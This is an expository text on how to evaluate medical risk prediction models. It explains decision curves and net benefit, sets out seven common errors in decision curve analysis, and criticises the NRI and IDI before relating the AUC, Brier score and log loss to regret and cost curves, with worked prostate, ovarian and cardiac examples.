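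Doctors have to assess about 69 women with ADNEX (1 divided by the gain in net benefit, 0.0144) for each net true positive it adds, or about 8 women for each unneeded advanced operation it avoids. That seems worthwhile if the women are having the necessary ultrasound scan anyway, but it would not be if the assessment were dangerous.

Vickers and colleagues describe another method, which subtracts a "test harm" from the model's net benefit. The test harm is the reciprocal of the largest number of people the investigators would be willing to test to find one event if the test were perfect. Someone who would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer would set it at 1/30, or 0.033. The two methods agree. A gain of 0.0144 is smaller than a test harm of 0.033, and a test tradeoff of 69 is more than the acceptable 30.

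*A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* uses the test tradeoff to choose between an 18-gene test and a cheaper 7-gene version. For each additional true positive, doctors would have to do at least 229 of the larger tests in one comparison and 122 in another, and the paper concludes that the extra genes are not worth measuring. Allowing for uncertainty about how to process the data turned the 229 into a range from 126 to 1,369. The test tradeoff is the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit, so it varies widely when the gain is close to zero. A very large test tradeoff is therefore better read as "hardly any gain" than as a precise number of tests.

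### Drawing the curve

People disagree about the threshold, so net benefit at a single threshold, such as 10%, will not satisfy everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities. In the procedure Vickers and colleagues describe, the analyst chooses a threshold, counts the true and false positives, calculates the net benefit, and repeats these steps across the range. The analyst then does the same for every other model or test and for the default strategies.

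Their example is a new blood marker in 100 men who are candidates for a biopsy because they have high prostate specific antigen (PSA) levels. Of these men, 25 have high-grade cancer, the kind worth finding early. The marker is positive in 72 men, 22 of whom have high-grade cancer. Because the marker is either positive or negative, it flags the same men at every threshold, and only the weight on the 50 false positives changes. The net benefits are as follows.

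| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0 |

Each column is one line on the graph. The line for intervening on nobody is flat at zero. The line for intervening on everybody starts at the prevalence when the threshold is 0%, falls as the threshold rises because false positives are given more weight, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, here 25%.

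A risk model's curve runs between these lines and usually joins them at the ends. The two-risk model's curve joins them at thresholds below 2.9% and above 26.7%, where the model cannot change a decision. At a threshold of 10%, which lies between its two risks, the model has a net benefit of 0.056, and both defaults have a net benefit of zero. Unlike this model, a miscalibrated one can have a lower net benefit than a default, and people would then be better off without it.

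The horizontal axis should include the thresholds that reasonable people might have for the decision, and no others. Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might justify the range of 5% to 20% in the prostate example. This urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so 10% is the natural centre. More aggressive colleagues might go down to 6% or 7%. Below 5% a biopsy makes no sense, because that is roughly the prevalence among 70-year-old men in general, and because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients, or people who dislike medical procedures, might want a 15% risk first, but few would refuse a biopsy at more than 20%. Choosing this range does not require finding a single "correct" threshold. If experts do agree on one, Kerr and colleagues point out that the net benefit at that threshold is enough and no curve is necessary.

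### Reading the curve

Kerr and colleagues advise reading a decision curve vertically. At each threshold, the highest line shows the best strategy for anyone with that threshold. In the table, biopsying everyone is best at 5% and 10%, and using the marker is best at 15% and 20%. These two strategies' lines cross at about 11%, because 3 of the 28 men with a negative marker (10.7%) have high-grade cancer. A man with a lower threshold should want a biopsy even if his marker is negative.

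The marker therefore helps some decision-makers and harms others, so the study would not justify recommending it to all men with a high PSA. The study also evaluated a statistical model that had the highest net benefit of all the strategies from 5% to 20%, which makes it useful to everyone with a threshold in that range. Van Calster and colleagues similarly found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

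Comparing net benefit across thresholds is meaningless, because each false positive counts more heavily against true positives at a higher threshold. Comparing a net benefit at 5% with one at 20% is like comparing two profits calculated at different exchange rates. Nearly every decision curve falls from left to right because of this change in weighting, not because decisions get worse as the threshold rises.

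A decision curve is for evaluating a model, not for use in consultations. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the results of a drug trial, which doctors use to judge whether the drug works but don't look up again for each prescription. Once a decision curve has shown that a model is worth using, doctors and patients need only the patient's predicted risk and their own view of the benefits and harms.

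### Seven common errors

*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) counts over 1,500 papers from 2022 alone with the phrase "decision curve analysis" in the abstract, and describes seven errors in such papers. Vickers and colleagues recall speakers who showed a decision curve and then admitted they did not understand it. However, Capogrosso (2019), in *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors*, found that 92% of reviewed studies interpreted their curves correctly.

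Some papers present a decision curve and conclude that the model is "clinically useful" without naming the decision, that is, what would happen to a patient above the threshold. Readers then cannot judge which thresholds are reasonable. In Capogrosso's review, 81% of studies reported the decision clearly. Papers need not name a decision for a general prognostic model that helps people with cancer plan their lives, for example whether to retire or visit their children, because there are too many decisions to list.

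A decision curve shows too wide a range of thresholds if its horizontal axis runs from 0% to 100%. A biopsy threshold of 80% implies that an unnecessary biopsy is four times as bad as a missed cancer, which no sensible patient believes. *Construction and Verification of Risk Predicting Models*, a 2022 study of blood clots after prostate surgery, reports a net benefit at thresholds from 8% to 100%. At the top of that range, a doctor would give preventive treatment only to patients who were practically certain to have a clot. Starting the axis at 0% is harmless if the lowest reasonable threshold is 5% or 10%.

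The line for intervening on everybody drops steeply at high thresholds. If the vertical axis extends far enough to show all of it, most of the graph is empty space below zero and the lines of interest are squashed together at the top. Cutting the axis at about −0.01 fixes this. Cutting it above zero is a worse error, because readers then cannot see where a strategy starts to do harm.

The other drawing error is leaving in statistical noise, which makes the line jagged. In a small data set, there may be no patients with a predicted risk of exactly 12% and several with 13%, so the net benefit jumps between two nearly identical thresholds. Calculating it every 2.5 percentage points and smoothing the line removes most of this noise. Some statisticians prefer to show the unsmoothed curve, and either choice is defensible as long as nobody treats a single spike as a finding.

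Choosing the threshold from the curve is a more serious mistake, as in "the model was superior between 30% and 40%, so patients above that risk should have the intervention." *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a cancer model that beats the defaults only at thresholds from 25% to 50%. Doctors usually biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where this model does worse than a biopsy for everybody, so the right conclusion is not to use the model, rather than to use it at thresholds from 25% to 50%.

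As with cutoffs that maximise accuracy, the threshold cannot be chosen from the data alone. Kerr and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit tends to give a value that is too low, because decision curves slope downwards, and that choosing the one with the widest gap between the model and the defaults tends to give a value that is too high.

Other papers plot the right curve over the right range but draw conclusions that ignore it. They usually claim that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range" when a default strategy did better at the thresholds that matter. A positive net benefit means only that the model is better than treating nobody. *Exploratory analysis of predictors of ventricular aneurysm*, a 2024 study of patients who had had a heart attack, reports a positive net benefit for thresholds between 0% and 60%. Treating everybody also has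 a positive net benefit at any threshold below the prevalence, and for ADNEX it reaches 0.428 at a threshold of 10%. It is more informative to report that the model beat both defaults.

Many researchers make the last error on the list, which is to correct the AUC for overfitting but not the decision curve. Overfitting makes a model look better in the data used to build it than it will in new patients. The error is hard to see on the graph, but the sign is an "optimism-corrected" AUC with no mention of correction next to the curve. Of the studies in Capogrosso's review that validated a model internally and corrected for overfitting, 61% did not make clear whether they had corrected the curve too. The blood clot study's range of 0.08 to 1 comes from the same patients whose data were used to build the model.

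Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, compared corrections for overfitting in simulations and found that repeated 10-fold cross-validation worked best. The researcher splits the patients into ten groups, fits the model on nine and predicts risks in the tenth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. Every patient then has a prediction from a model that did not use their data. Repeating the whole process with new random splits and averaging the results reduces the influence of any one split. The same predictions can be used to calculate both the AUC and the net benefit, so correcting the curve takes little extra work.

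## Why summaries of changed risks can mislead: reclassification and integrated discrimination

Medical researchers often want to know whether a new marker, such as a blood protein or a scan result, is worth adding to an existing risk model. They can answer this with a decision curve that has a line for each model. Many papers instead summarise how people's predicted risks change when the marker is added, usually with the net reclassification index (NRI) and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) proposed both in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*.

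### Why the AUC disappointed people

By the mid-2000s cardiologists had a long list of candidate markers for heart disease, but hardly any of them raised the AUC much. Adding a score made of several biomarkers to the standard risk factors raised it from 0.76 to 0.77. Ridker and colleagues added C-reactive protein and a parent's history of heart attack to a model for women, and the AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.808. If a model already discriminates fairly well, a marker needs a very strong association of its own with the event to raise the AUC much, and none of the new markers had an association nearly that strong. Although some researchers concluded that they had to wait for better markers, others started looking for an alternative to the AUC.

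Ridker's team had also sorted people into four risk categories, and about 30% of them changed category under the new model. The team counted a move as successful if the event rate among the people who moved matched their new category. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the 10–20% category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them go on to have the event. The move counts as successful because the event rate is 25%. Pencina and colleagues thought this was too generous, because the move was an improvement for those 25 people but a mistake for the other 75. They argued that events and nonevents should be counted separately.

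The net reclassification improvement (NRI) counts a rise in predicted risk as an improvement for people who had the event and a mistake for people who did not. This is questionable. If 25 of 100 people had the event, then 25% was an accurate risk for the whole group, including the 75 who did not have it. Some of the NRI's worst failures come from ignoring whether the new risks are accurate.

### The NRI and the IDI

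With people sorted into risk categories by the old model and again by the new one, the definition is

NRI = (share of events moving up − share of events moving down) + (share of nonevents moving down − share of nonevents moving up)

Pencina and colleagues applied the NRI to 3,264 participants in the Framingham Offspring Study, 183 of whom had a first coronary event within ten years. The new model added HDL cholesterol to the usual risk factors, and the risk categories were below 6%, 6–20% and above 20%. Of the 183 people who had an event, 29 moved up a category and 7 moved down, a net gain of 22/183, or 0.120. Of the 3,081 who did not, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, a net gain of 1/3,081, or about 0.0003. The NRI was 0.121, with a P value below 0.001. The AUC rose only from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant.

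A net 23 of 3,264 people, or 0.7%, moved in the right direction. The NRI of 0.121 does not mean that 12% of people were better classified, because the NRI adds shares of two groups of very different sizes and can be as high as 2.

The IDI uses the size of each change and needs no categories:

IDI = (mean risk of events − mean risk of nonevents) under the new model − the same gap under the old model

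In the HDL example, the mean predicted risk rose from 12.0% to 12.8% among people who had events and barely changed among those who did not, and the IDI was 0.009. The IDI is called "integrated" because it can also be calculated by averaging over all thresholds. Somebody with a predicted risk of 12% is above 12% of the thresholds between 0% and 100%, so the mean risk of people with events equals the model's sensitivity averaged over every threshold. Likewise, the mean risk of people without events equals the average false positive rate. The IDI is therefore the gain in the Youden index averaged over all thresholds, with a threshold of 90% given the same weight as one of 7.5%. Pencina and colleagues noticed this and suggested that a weight function could emphasise the thresholds of most interest.

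The original NRI depends on where the categories begin and end, and in many fields nobody has agreed on any. In 2011 Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg extended the index so that any rise in predicted risk counts as a move up and any fall as a move down. If everyone's risk changes at least slightly, this category-free NRI simplifies to

category-free NRI = 2 × (share of events whose risk rises − share of nonevents whose risk rises)

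### Greenland's objection

When the first paper appeared, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected in *The need for reorientation toward cost‐effective prediction* (2007) that indices without cutpoints take in irrelevant information, and argued that researchers should judge predictions by their costs. The category-free NRI takes in irrelevant information because it counts changes in risk regardless of their size or where on the scale they happen.

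The category-free net reclassification improvement (NRI) counts the direction of each change in predicted risk but ignores its size. Researchers added the coronary calcium score, which measures calcium in the heart's arteries on a CT scan, to a heart disease model for 5,878 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, 209 of whom had a coronary event over a median of 5.8 years. The category-free NRI was about 0.70, the sum of 0.378 for people who had events and 0.319 for those who did not. However, the new five-year risk was within one percentage point of the old one for 21% of people who had events and 53% of those who did not. Among people without events, a fall in risk from 1.2% to 1.1% counted as much as a fall from 15% to 2%.

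Most changes in risk don't cross anyone's treatment threshold, so it matters where on the scale they occur. If a person who will have a heart attack goes from a predicted risk of 40% to 45%, the category-free NRI rises, although the doctor would have prescribed a statin either way. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* describes simulations that add a predictor to a strong model. The gain in net benefit was largest when the population's average risk was close to the threshold, where many people's treatment depends on a small change in risk. The NRI measures instead fell at first as average risk rose towards the threshold.

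The category-free NRI leaves out both things, so it can stay the same while a marker's usefulness shrinks almost to nothing. Suppose a marker's mean is 0.8 standard deviations higher in events than in nonevents, and within each group the marker is normally distributed and unrelated to the old predictors. Adding it raises a person's predicted risk whenever the marker is above the midpoint between the two means, whatever the risk was before. That happens to 65.54% of events and 34.46% of nonevents, so the category-free NRI is 2 × 0.3108, or 0.622, for any old model. The table shows what the same marker adds to three old models when prevalence and threshold are both 10%.

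| AUC of old model | AUC with the marker | Category-free NRI | Gain in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.622 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.622 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.622 | 0.001 |

The marker is worth 31 extra true positives per 1,000 people in the first row and one in the last. The index's value of 0.622 could still be defended as a measure of the marker's own strength, which is the same in each row. Cook notes that for normally distributed markers the category-free NRI tracks the odds ratio, and so behaves like a measure of association. For other markers it can be erratic. But even a strong association isn't enough reason for a doctor to order the test, since the old predictors may already predict the outcome well.

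### How exaggeration raises the score

Suppose we replace the two-risk model's calibrated risks of 26.7% and 2.9% with 50% and 1%. The new model adds no information, and its risks are wrong.

| | Calibrated | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 26.7% and 2.9% | 50% and 1% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.095 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0 | −0.014 |
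| Gap between mean risks of events and nonevents | 0.132 | 0.272 |

The AUC is the same, but the Brier score is now worse than the 0.090 that comes from assigning everyone the prevalence as their risk. At a threshold of 30%, acting on the inflated risk of 50% does more harm than good. The NRI and IDI still show a large improvement. The high-risk group, whose predicted risks move up, includes 80% of the events and 24% of the nonevents, so the category-free NRI is 1.11. The IDI is 0.272 − 0.132, or 0.14, more than 15 times the IDI for HDL cholesterol in the Framingham data.

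*Net Reclassification Index* (2015), a blog post by a critic of the measure, uses a similar example and calls it silly because nobody would spoil a good model on purpose. But models often exaggerate differences in risk by accident. A regression fitted to a small sample typically gives risks that are too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people, as in the table.

Hilden and Gerds (2013), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, showed the problem with the NRI and IDI in cancer data and in simulations. Both measures could show an "improvement" over the model that had generated the simulated data, without any extra information, even though that model is by definition the best possible one. Hilden and Gerds note that nobody can inflate the AUC or the Brier score in this way, by accident or on purpose. The NRI is not a proper measure, because a wrong set of probabilities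 can have a higher expected NRI than the correct set.

### Useless markers in new data

Testing a model on new people is the usual remedy for overfitting, but it does not work reliably for the NRI. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, used a simulated cohort of 10,000 people, each with a baseline risk score, one marker that predicts heart disease and four unrelated to it. They fitted models to 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581.

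Adding the four useless markers lowered the AUC in the test data by 0.012, as it should, since the markers only add noise. Yet the category-free NRI was 0.129 and a two-category NRI with a cutoff at 1% was 0.023, both with P values below 0.001. In 100 repetitions with different random splits, the category-free NRI was significantly positive 62 times and the two-category NRI 82 times, while the AUC never rose significantly. Pepe and colleagues recommend not using the NRI at all. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, also found positive NRIs for useless markers in further simulations, and proved, for a theoretical example, that a miscalibrated model with an uninformative marker has a positive NRI.

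Noise pushes more events than nonevents upwards because of the shape of the probability scale, according to *Net Reclassification Index*. Logistic regression adds up the effects of its predictors on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A useless marker gets a nonzero coefficient by chance in the training data, so it pushes new people's log-odds up or down at random. For somebody with a risk of 10%, a push upwards adds more to the probability than an equal push downwards takes away. The fitted model still gets the average risk about right, so the large rises must be fewer than the small falls, and most low-risk people's risks fall. For people with risks above 50%, the imbalance is reversed and most risks rise.

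Suppose there are 1,000 new people, half with an accurate risk of 40% and half with an accurate risk of 10%, and a useless marker shifts the log-odds by 0.5 for each standard deviation. Predicted risk rises for about 48% of the 40% group and 42% of the 10% group. The 250 events include 200 people from the 40% group, while the 750 nonevents include only 300 of them. Risks therefore rise for about 47% of events and 44.5% of nonevents, which gives a category-free NRI of about 0.05. The models are roughly calibrated on average, so comparing the mean predicted risk with the event rate would not reveal the problem. The index counts the direction of each change and ignores its size, so among low-risk people the small falls outweigh the large rises because there are more of them.

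### P values

The 2008 paper included a test of whether an NRI differs from zero. It divides the index by a standard error that depends on how many people moved:

standard error = √(events who moved ÷ events² + nonevents who moved ÷ nonevents²)

In the HDL example, 36 events and 347 nonevents changed category. The standard error is 0.033, so the z statistic is 0.121/0.033, or about 3.6, which is why the P value was so small. The formula treats both models as fixed, although their coefficients depend on which people happened to be in the training data.

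Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, measured how often the NRI test wrongly declares useless markers useful. They repeatedly drew 420 people to fit the models and another 420 or 840 to test them, from a population of 10,000 with an event rate of 10.2% and four useless markers. A valid test at the 5% level should make this error about 5% of the time. The NRI test made it 63.0% of the time in the training data and 18.8% to 34.4% of the time in the test data. The likelihood ratio test, a standard test of whether a predictor belongs in a model, was wrong about 5% of the time, and the change in AUC rarely gave false positives. Janes and colleagues call for an end to NRI P values in scientific papers.

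These rates are lower than the 62% and 82% in the simulation with 9,581 test subjects, probably because that test set was much larger. A larger test set reduces the standard error but not the upward bias, so the false result becomes more statistically significant.

The two-category NRI also weights events and nonevents by the event rate rather than by the risk threshold. At a 10.2% event rate, it gives one event the weight of about nine nonevents, whereas a 1% threshold implies a weight of 99. Noise that pushes some low-risk people below the 1% cutoff can therefore raise the NRI even though it leaves a person whose preferences match that threshold worse off.

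### Three verdicts on the calcium score

Errors in the exchange rate between events and nonevents also affect real markers and well-fitted models. One example is the calcium data with a 10% threshold for five-year risk.

| | Events (209) | Nonevents (5,669) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old model | 37 | 248 |
| Flagged with the calcium score | 77 | 404 |
| Difference | +40 | +156 |

With two categories, moving up means becoming flagged. The event part of the NRI is therefore the change in sensitivity, 40/209 = 0.1914, and the nonevent part is the change in specificity, −156/5,669 = −0.0275. The sum is 0.164, which looks like a substantial improvement.

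Some researchers object that this gives the 209 events as much influence as the 5,669 nonevents, and instead weight each group by its share of the population. The result is (40 − 156)/5,878, or −0.020. By this measure, adding the calcium score makes classification worse, because it creates 116 more mistakes than it corrects.

The change in net benefit at a 10% threshold is

(40 − 156 × 1/9)/5,878 = +0.0039

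or about four more net true positives per 1,000 people.

All three calculations use the same 40 extra events and 156 extra nonevents, and differ only in how many false positives they count as equal to one true positive. The population-weighted index uses one, which is right only for a threshold of 50%. The NRI, like the Youden index, implies a threshold equal to the event rate, which is 3.6% here, so it uses 27. Net benefit uses nine because the threshold is 10%. The new model flags about four extra nonevents for every extra event, which is worthwhile for someone willing to accept nine false positives per true positive but not for someone who will accept only one.

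Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, make the same criticism of the population-weighted version, which its supporters call the absolute NRI. They point out that under this index, leaving nine people who will have a cardiovascular event untreated counts as an improvement if it spares ten others unnecessary treatment, a trade hardly any cardiologist would accept.

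In the calcium data, the ordinary NRI has the right sign but overstates the improvement. Multiplying it by the event rate puts it on the same scale as net benefit and gives 0.0058, about 50% more than the actual net benefit gain of 0.0039. In other data, the sign could also be wrong. If the calcium score had flagged 600 more nonevents instead of 156, the NRI would still be positive, at 0.086, but net benefit would fall by 0.0045.

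Even the gain of 0.0039 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have fitted and compared the models on the same people. It amounts to one net true positive for every 259 people scanned, and each CT scan costs money and exposes the person to radiation.

### Weighting the NRI by costs

Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg included a remedy for the wrong exchange rate in their 2011 paper. Their weighted NRI multiplies the net number of events moving up by the savings from flagging an event, and the net number of nonevents moving down by the savings from not flagging a nonevent. These savings are the benefit B and the harm H that set the threshold. With two categories, the net number of events moving up is the gain in true positives (TP), and the net number of nonevents moving down is the drop in false positives (FP), so

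weighted NRI = B × (change in TP)/N − H × (change in FP)/N

Dividing by B gives

(change in TP)/N − (change in FP)/N × H/B

This is the change in net benefit, since H/B is the odds at the threshold. In the calcium data, B is nine times H, so the weighted NRI in units of H is (9 × 40 − 156)/5,878, or 0.035 per person. Dividing by nine gives the same 0.0039 as before.

Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, showed that the weighted NRI, net benefit and relative utility are transformations of one another, so they always rank two models the same way. The ordinary NRI can rank them differently. In data on 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, adding the tumour marker CA-125 to a model gave a negative NRI but a gain on the other three measures. This can happen when the threshold is below the prevalence, which was 28% in these data.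 At that prevalence, the NRI treats about 2.6 false positives as cancelling out one detected cancer, while a surgeon with a threshold of 10% would accept nine. A marker that added five false positives for each extra cancer detected would therefore have a negative NRI but be useful to the surgeon.

### More than two categories

The weighting is harder to follow with three or more categories, because a move counts the same however many categories it crosses. A person with the event who moves from high risk to low risk may lose both drugs and lifestyle advice, while one who moves from high to medium may lose only the drugs. Both moves subtract the same amount from the NRI.

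With cutoffs at 3% and 10%, the calcium score has a three-category NRI of 0.25. This is close to the sum of the NRIs at each cutoff alone, 0.084 at 3% and 0.164 at 10%, because hardly anyone crosses both cutoffs. Adding a cutoff therefore usually increases the NRI even though the models have not changed. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* looked at studies that added CT markers to the Framingham risk score and found that those with the most cutoffs reported the largest NRIs, probably for this reason.

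Net benefit at each cutoff is more informative. At 3%, the new model flags 6 more events and 314 fewer nonevents, and net benefit rises by 0.0027. At 10%, it flags 40 more events but also 156 more nonevents. Using the calcium score therefore spares many people the milder intervention but exposes some healthy people to the stronger one. The nonevent part of the three-category NRI combines these opposite changes in nonevents into one small positive number, 0.023, so neither can be seen.

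Doctors are often most interested in people at intermediate risk, for whom an extra test seems most likely to settle the decision, so some papers calculate the NRI for that group alone. Cook warns that this can produce a large and statistically significant result even when risks change at random. Within the middle category, events tend to start near the top and nonevents near the bottom, so random changes move more events over the upper boundary and more nonevents over the lower one. Calculating the NRI for the whole population corrects for this by including people who move into the middle category from either side. Among people whose old risk was between 3% and 10%, the calcium score's NRI is 0.55, more than double the NRI for everyone. Some of the difference may be real, but we can't tell how much from the NRI alone.

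The CT review found that the NRIs in 15 studies ranged from −0.083 to 0.785, with a median of 0.249, and that about 69% of studies drew strong conclusions from them. The practice continues in *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score for Asian and American Indian*, a study of women who had served in the US military, which uses three risk categories and counts any positive NRI as an improvement.

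### What defenders of the measures have answered

Pencina and colleagues meant the new measures to be used alongside others. In 2008 they wrote that a gain in AUC should remain the first criterion, that the choice of categories was somewhat arbitrary, and that researchers must also check calibration. Many later papers left out these cautions.

Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) responded to Hilden and Gerds's examples in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025), Leening and colleagues argued that the examples did not apply because they used miscalibrated models, whereas the usual fitting methods automatically match the average predicted risk to the event rate.

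This reply is only partly convincing. The match holds in the data used for fitting but can fail in new patients, and a model that matches the average can still predict risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The useless markers above scored well in models fitted in the ordinary way. Cook mentions a more practical suggestion from the same group, to recalibrate both models to the new population before comparing them. That should remove much of the distortion if the aim is to judge the marker itself, but it no longer tests the models as doctors would use them.

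The IDI is easier to defend than the NRI. In a calibrated model, the gap between the mean risks of events and nonevents equals 1 − B/B₀, where B is the model's Brier score and B₀ is the Brier score when everyone is assigned the prevalence. For the calibrated two-risk model, this is 1 − 0.0781/0.09 = 0.132, the gap in the table. For calibrated models, the IDI is therefore a rescaled improvement in the Brier score, which is why Cook describes it as proper in large samples. The equality fails for the exaggerated model, which is not calibrated and has a gap of 0.272 where the formula gives −0.05. Even for calibrated models, the IDI does not account for the harm of a false positive or a false negative.

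Both sides agree about reporting the two parts of the NRI separately. Pepe (2011), in *Problems with risk reclassification methods for evaluating prediction models*, recommended this along with showing the whole reclassification table, and Leening and Pencina recommend it too. With two categories, a reader who knows the prevalence can then work out the change in net benefit:

change in net benefit = prevalence × event part + (1 − prevalence) × nonevent part × odds at the threshold

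For the calcium score this is 0.0356 × 0.191 − 0.9644 × 0.0275 × 1/9, which again comes to 0.0039. The calculation works only if the category boundary is the threshold at which people would act and the paper reports both parts. At least 44% of the studies in the CT review did not always report both.

When no meaningful threshold exists, Leening and Pencina suggest a two-category NRI with the cutoff at the event rate. Its advantages, according to Cook, are that it is proper and that it equals both the difference between the two models' highest Youden indices and the difference between their highest standardised net benefits. The exchange rate built into the NRI matches a threshold equal to the event rate, so this cutoff makes the index internally consistent. However, it also makes the event rate everyone's threshold, which has the same drawback as choosing a cutoff with the Youden index.

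Enserro and Miller tested whether 95% confidence intervals for these measures contained the true value about 95% of the time. They simulated models with a useless, weak, moderate or strong added marker, using samples of 300 and 2,000 people and event rates of 10% and 50%. In 66% of the logistic regression scenarios, intervals from the standard formulas contained the true value too rarely. The formulas were reliable only for strong markers. Enserro and Miller recommend the percentile bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times, recalculates the measure each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results. These intervals mostly erred on the cautious side but were not much wider than the others.

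In the calcium data, the formula gives an interval of 0.125 to 0.258 for the event part of the NRI at the 10% threshold, while an interval based on a bootstrap standard error runs from 0.097 to 0.286. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in a study with only 209 events. With either interval, the full NRI still gives each event the same weight as 27 nonevents.

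## Why averages over all thresholds can mislead: AUC, the Brier score and log loss

Suppose doctors have two tests for a disease that 10% of their patients have. Test A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40%. Test B has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so A has an AUC of 0.65 and B has 0.725. If each patient's predicted risk is the proportion of patients with the same test result who have the disease, B also has the better Brier score (0.071 against 0.087) and the better log loss (0.259 against 0.304). But A has the higher net benefit at low risk thresholds.

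| Threshold | Test A | Test B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.141 | 0.031 | −0.286 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, A is the best strategy, and a doctor who chose B for its AUC would do worse than one who treated everybody. Among 1,000 patients, A finds 40 more events than B but produces 495 more false positives. At this threshold, 19 false positives cancel out one true positive, so the extra 495 cancel out about 26 and A is ahead by 14. At a threshold of 30%, the same 495 cancel out 212 true positives, and B is far ahead. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of about 7.5%.

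Two models, PCPT and Sunnybrook, predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer in a man with a high PSA level. In one comparison, Sunnybrook had an AUC of 0.67 and PCPT 0.61, but Sunnybrook was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist cannot tell from these results whether Sunnybrook's better ranking makes up for its miscalibration, or whether 0.61 is high enough for PCPT to be worth using. Decision curves made both questions irrelevant, because neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone unless the threshold was above about 30%, and few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

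### Regret

The AUC, the Brier score and log loss are all related to net benefit, because each can be written as an average of regret over some set of thresholds. Regret is the expected loss from a model's decisions minus the expected loss from perfect decisions.

The road authority's problem gives the formula. If ice on an ungritted road costs 1, gritting costs c, which is both the cost-loss ratio and the threshold. An authority with perfect forecasts would pay c every time ice formed and nothing otherwise. A false alarm costs c more than that. A missed freeze costs 1 instead of c, which is 1 − c more. Averaged over everyone, or every night,

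regret = c × FP/N + (1 − c) × FN/N

At a threshold of 5%, test A has a regret of 0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0365, and test B has 0.0498. Flores and colleagues give the link to net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence − regret/(1 − c)

For A this is 0.1 − 0.0365/0.95 = 0.062, as in the table. At any one threshold, the prevalence and 1 − c are the same for every model, so the model with the lowest regret has the highest net benefit. Rankings can differ when we average over several thresholds, because the average depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

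### Cost curves

Regret can be plotted against the cost ratio c, as net benefit is against the threshold. Drummond and Holte developed these plots, called cost curves, in computer science. The cost curve of a yes-or-no test is a straight line from the share of people who are false negatives, at c = 0, to the share who are false positives, at c = 1. Test A's line rises from 0.01 to 0.54, and test B's is nearly flat, falling from 0.05 to 0.045. The line for treating everyone rises from 0 to 0.9, and the line for treating no one falls from 0.1 to 0. Lower regret is better, and the lines for A and B cross at 7.5%, as their net benefit curves do.

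A model that predicts many different risks has one such line for every possible cutoff. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, explain that the cost curve is the lower edge of all these lines, so it shows the regret of users who always pick the best cutoff for their costs, a view they call optimistic. Most users would simply intervene when the predicted risk reaches c. Their regret forms a second curve, the Brier curve, which lies on or above the cost curve, and the gap between the two is the extra regret due to miscalibration.

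*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares Brier curves with decision curves. Both have the same horizontal axis, and at any one threshold the same model is always best on both. A decision curve is easier to read because its units are true positives at every threshold, while the meaning of a given change in regret on a Brier curve depends on the threshold. Cost curves, though, have a useful line for the best possible cutoffs. Millard and colleagues suggest adding its equivalent to decision curves, to show how much net benefit recalibration alone could gain. In their simulated data, recalibrating a model could gain a lot at thresholds between 10% and 60%. An analyst who saw only the ordinary decision curve might have discarded that model instead of recalibrating it.

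### What the Brier score and log loss average

The Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with every threshold weighted equally. If a person with predicted risk p has the event, every user whose threshold c is above p would fail to intervene, with regret 1 − c. Adding this up over the thresholds from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. If the person doesn't have the event, every user whose threshold c is below p would intervene needlessly, with regret c, which adds up to p²/2. These totals are half the squared errors that the Brier score averages.

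Nobody would require a 90% risk of cancer before a prostate biopsy, but the Brier score gives thresholds from 85% to 100% as much weight as those from 5% to 20%, the range that a urologist might call reasonable. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if an unnecessary intervention is worse than a missed case.

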